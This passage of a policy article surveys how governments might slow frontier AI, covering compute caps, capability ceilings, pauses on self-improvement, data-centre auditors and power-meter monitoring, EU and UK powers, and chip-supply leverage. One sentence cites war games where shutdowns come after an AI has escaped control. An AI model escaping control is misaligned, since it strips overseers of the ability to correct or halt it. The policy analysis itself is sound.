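- a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would write guidelines for a sudden rise in AI's abilities
- a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, a field with barely 50 people worldwide by some estimates
- better intelligence on Chinese AI research
- stronger defences against hacking and pandemics

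None of the steps would itself slow development, and two of them, supplying more electricity and making data centres easier to build, would speed it up. IFP chose measures that would be useful even if an intelligence explosion never came. This makes the package easier for a cautious official to accept, but a poor test of whether anyone would accept restraint.

IFP lists the downsides of delay without estimating their size. Slower AI progress could mean less economic growth, fewer new technologies and later cures for diseases. A badly designed rule could also handicap careful companies or give officials powers they might misuse. IFP adds that the US government could probably enforce limits at home today by threatening legal action, but that American companies might lose ground to Chinese ones if the country acted alone. IFP therefore wants the means of verifying a deal to be ready before one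 is needed.

### Tools a government could use at home

Kokotajlo thinks AI companies use about half of their computing power for research and training, and he proposes requiring them to use 80% for serving customers and 20% for research. Inspectors would need to know only roughly what each data centre was doing. He guesses that AI would progress 25–50% more slowly, while customers would pay less because more computing power would be available to them.

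The cap has two weaknesses. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of it will equal 50% of today's total in about 16 months, so the cap would have to tighten to keep working. An AI agent doing research also looks much like one working for a customer, so officials would have to count the company's own use of its agents as research. Otherwise, a fully automated laboratory could pass as a busy online service.

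A limit on capability growth restricts the result of AI development instead of the inputs. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would rise as companies proved that their safeguards worked. Their suggested measure is how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, though OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently. The fuller Chinese version of the UA.News report, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, gives these details and adds that OpenAI did not say what role the government would play.

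Dario Amodei wants Congress to bar companies, for 60 to 90 days, from using a much stronger new model to improve later ones, though they could use it for some safety work. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit this feedback loop to about four rounds a year. This applies Toby Ord's point that progress cannot run away if each round takes some minimum time. But a company could keep using its previous model for research during the wait, and it might avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of which counts as "much stronger".

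Chan and colleagues suggest working with data centre operators on ways to pause particular research workloads. Power meters could help officials find these workloads, because training a model and running a finished one draw electricity in different patterns, though a company might disguise one as the other. Chan and colleagues also suggest permanently placing auditors inside companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at American nuclear power stations. The auditors could tell officials which workload to pause.

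Testing is the cheapest of these measures. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already called in June for compulsory tests of the risks of automated research. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that tests and disclosure cost very little compared with a training run. Fear of falling behind China is therefore a weak reason to refuse them, even for an official who rejects all the others.

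### Would ready tools get used?

In Kokotajlo's roughly 100 war games, the United States and China often turn to a worldwide shutdown, but usually too late, after an AI has escaped control. If real governments behave like the players, preparation might let them act earlier. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows how quickly officials can use a power they already have. Regulators with standing powers sometimes act before anyone has been hurt. In March 1979, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five reactors to shut down because their designers had miscalculated how the pipes would withstand an earthquake.

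A regulator with the power to halt a product may still be slow to use it when its own country makes the product. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Britain and the European Union the day after that. The United States, where Boeing is based, followed on 13 March, although its aviation regulator had the same power and knew the aircraft best. An American regulator of AI would face similar pressure, as well as the argument that China would benefit from any American slowdown. Having regulatory powers ready probably helps leaders act quickly once they want restraint, but seems unlikely to make them more willing.

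### Governments without a leading laboratory

The Boeing case suggests that countries with less to lose might choose restraint more readily. Countries that cannot win the AI race still face its dangers, so in the games described earlier they would gain from a halt at any level of risk. But they have little frontier research of their own to stop, so for them restraint means limiting what American and Chinese companies do.

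The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also require them to reduce serious risks, or to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. So far it has used these powers to request information. But an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the EU's duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. European leaders also want a larger AI industry, and in 2025 they announced a plan to raise €200 billion of investment in it.

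Britain has gone less far. Its government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but its September 2026 update on AI policy listed no such bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. Britain tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute, and a law could reach some frontier research directly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain. That may make ministers more reluctant to legislate, since DeepMind could move its work elsewhere. Both records suggest that governments with less to win are still tempted to speed up, because those that are behind also fear depending on foreign AI.

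A government that chose restraint could use access to its market as leverage over AI companies. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after changing how it handled personal data. But companies can make such changes without slowing their research, and they can keep a model out of Europe while still using it in their own laboratories.

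Control over the chip supply would reach further. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of an international research group, proposes using such bottlenecks for a "hardwired pause". Factories would make chips that can run approved models but are impractical for training new ones, and countries would retire the older chips. According to the article, the pause could last a decade or more. It would take effect slowly, since the chips already in data centres could keep training models until countries retired them.

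The Netherlands and Germany could not easily do this against American wishes. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop production too. China can also put pressure on the Dutch. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025, China blocked exports of the company's chips, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months.

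A coalition would be harder to punish. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Alex Amadori, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers renounce superintelligence together and use trade restrictions to press others to join. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers in January 2026 to act together, including on AI, but his aim was independence from great powers and giant technology companies. Countries that host foreign data centres have more immediate leverage. IFP notes that both American and Chinese developers rely on computers in other countries, and that the White House says Moonshot AI trained China's best model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. A host government could inspect such a site or cut off its power on its own territory, although the developer could then move its work to a more permissive country.
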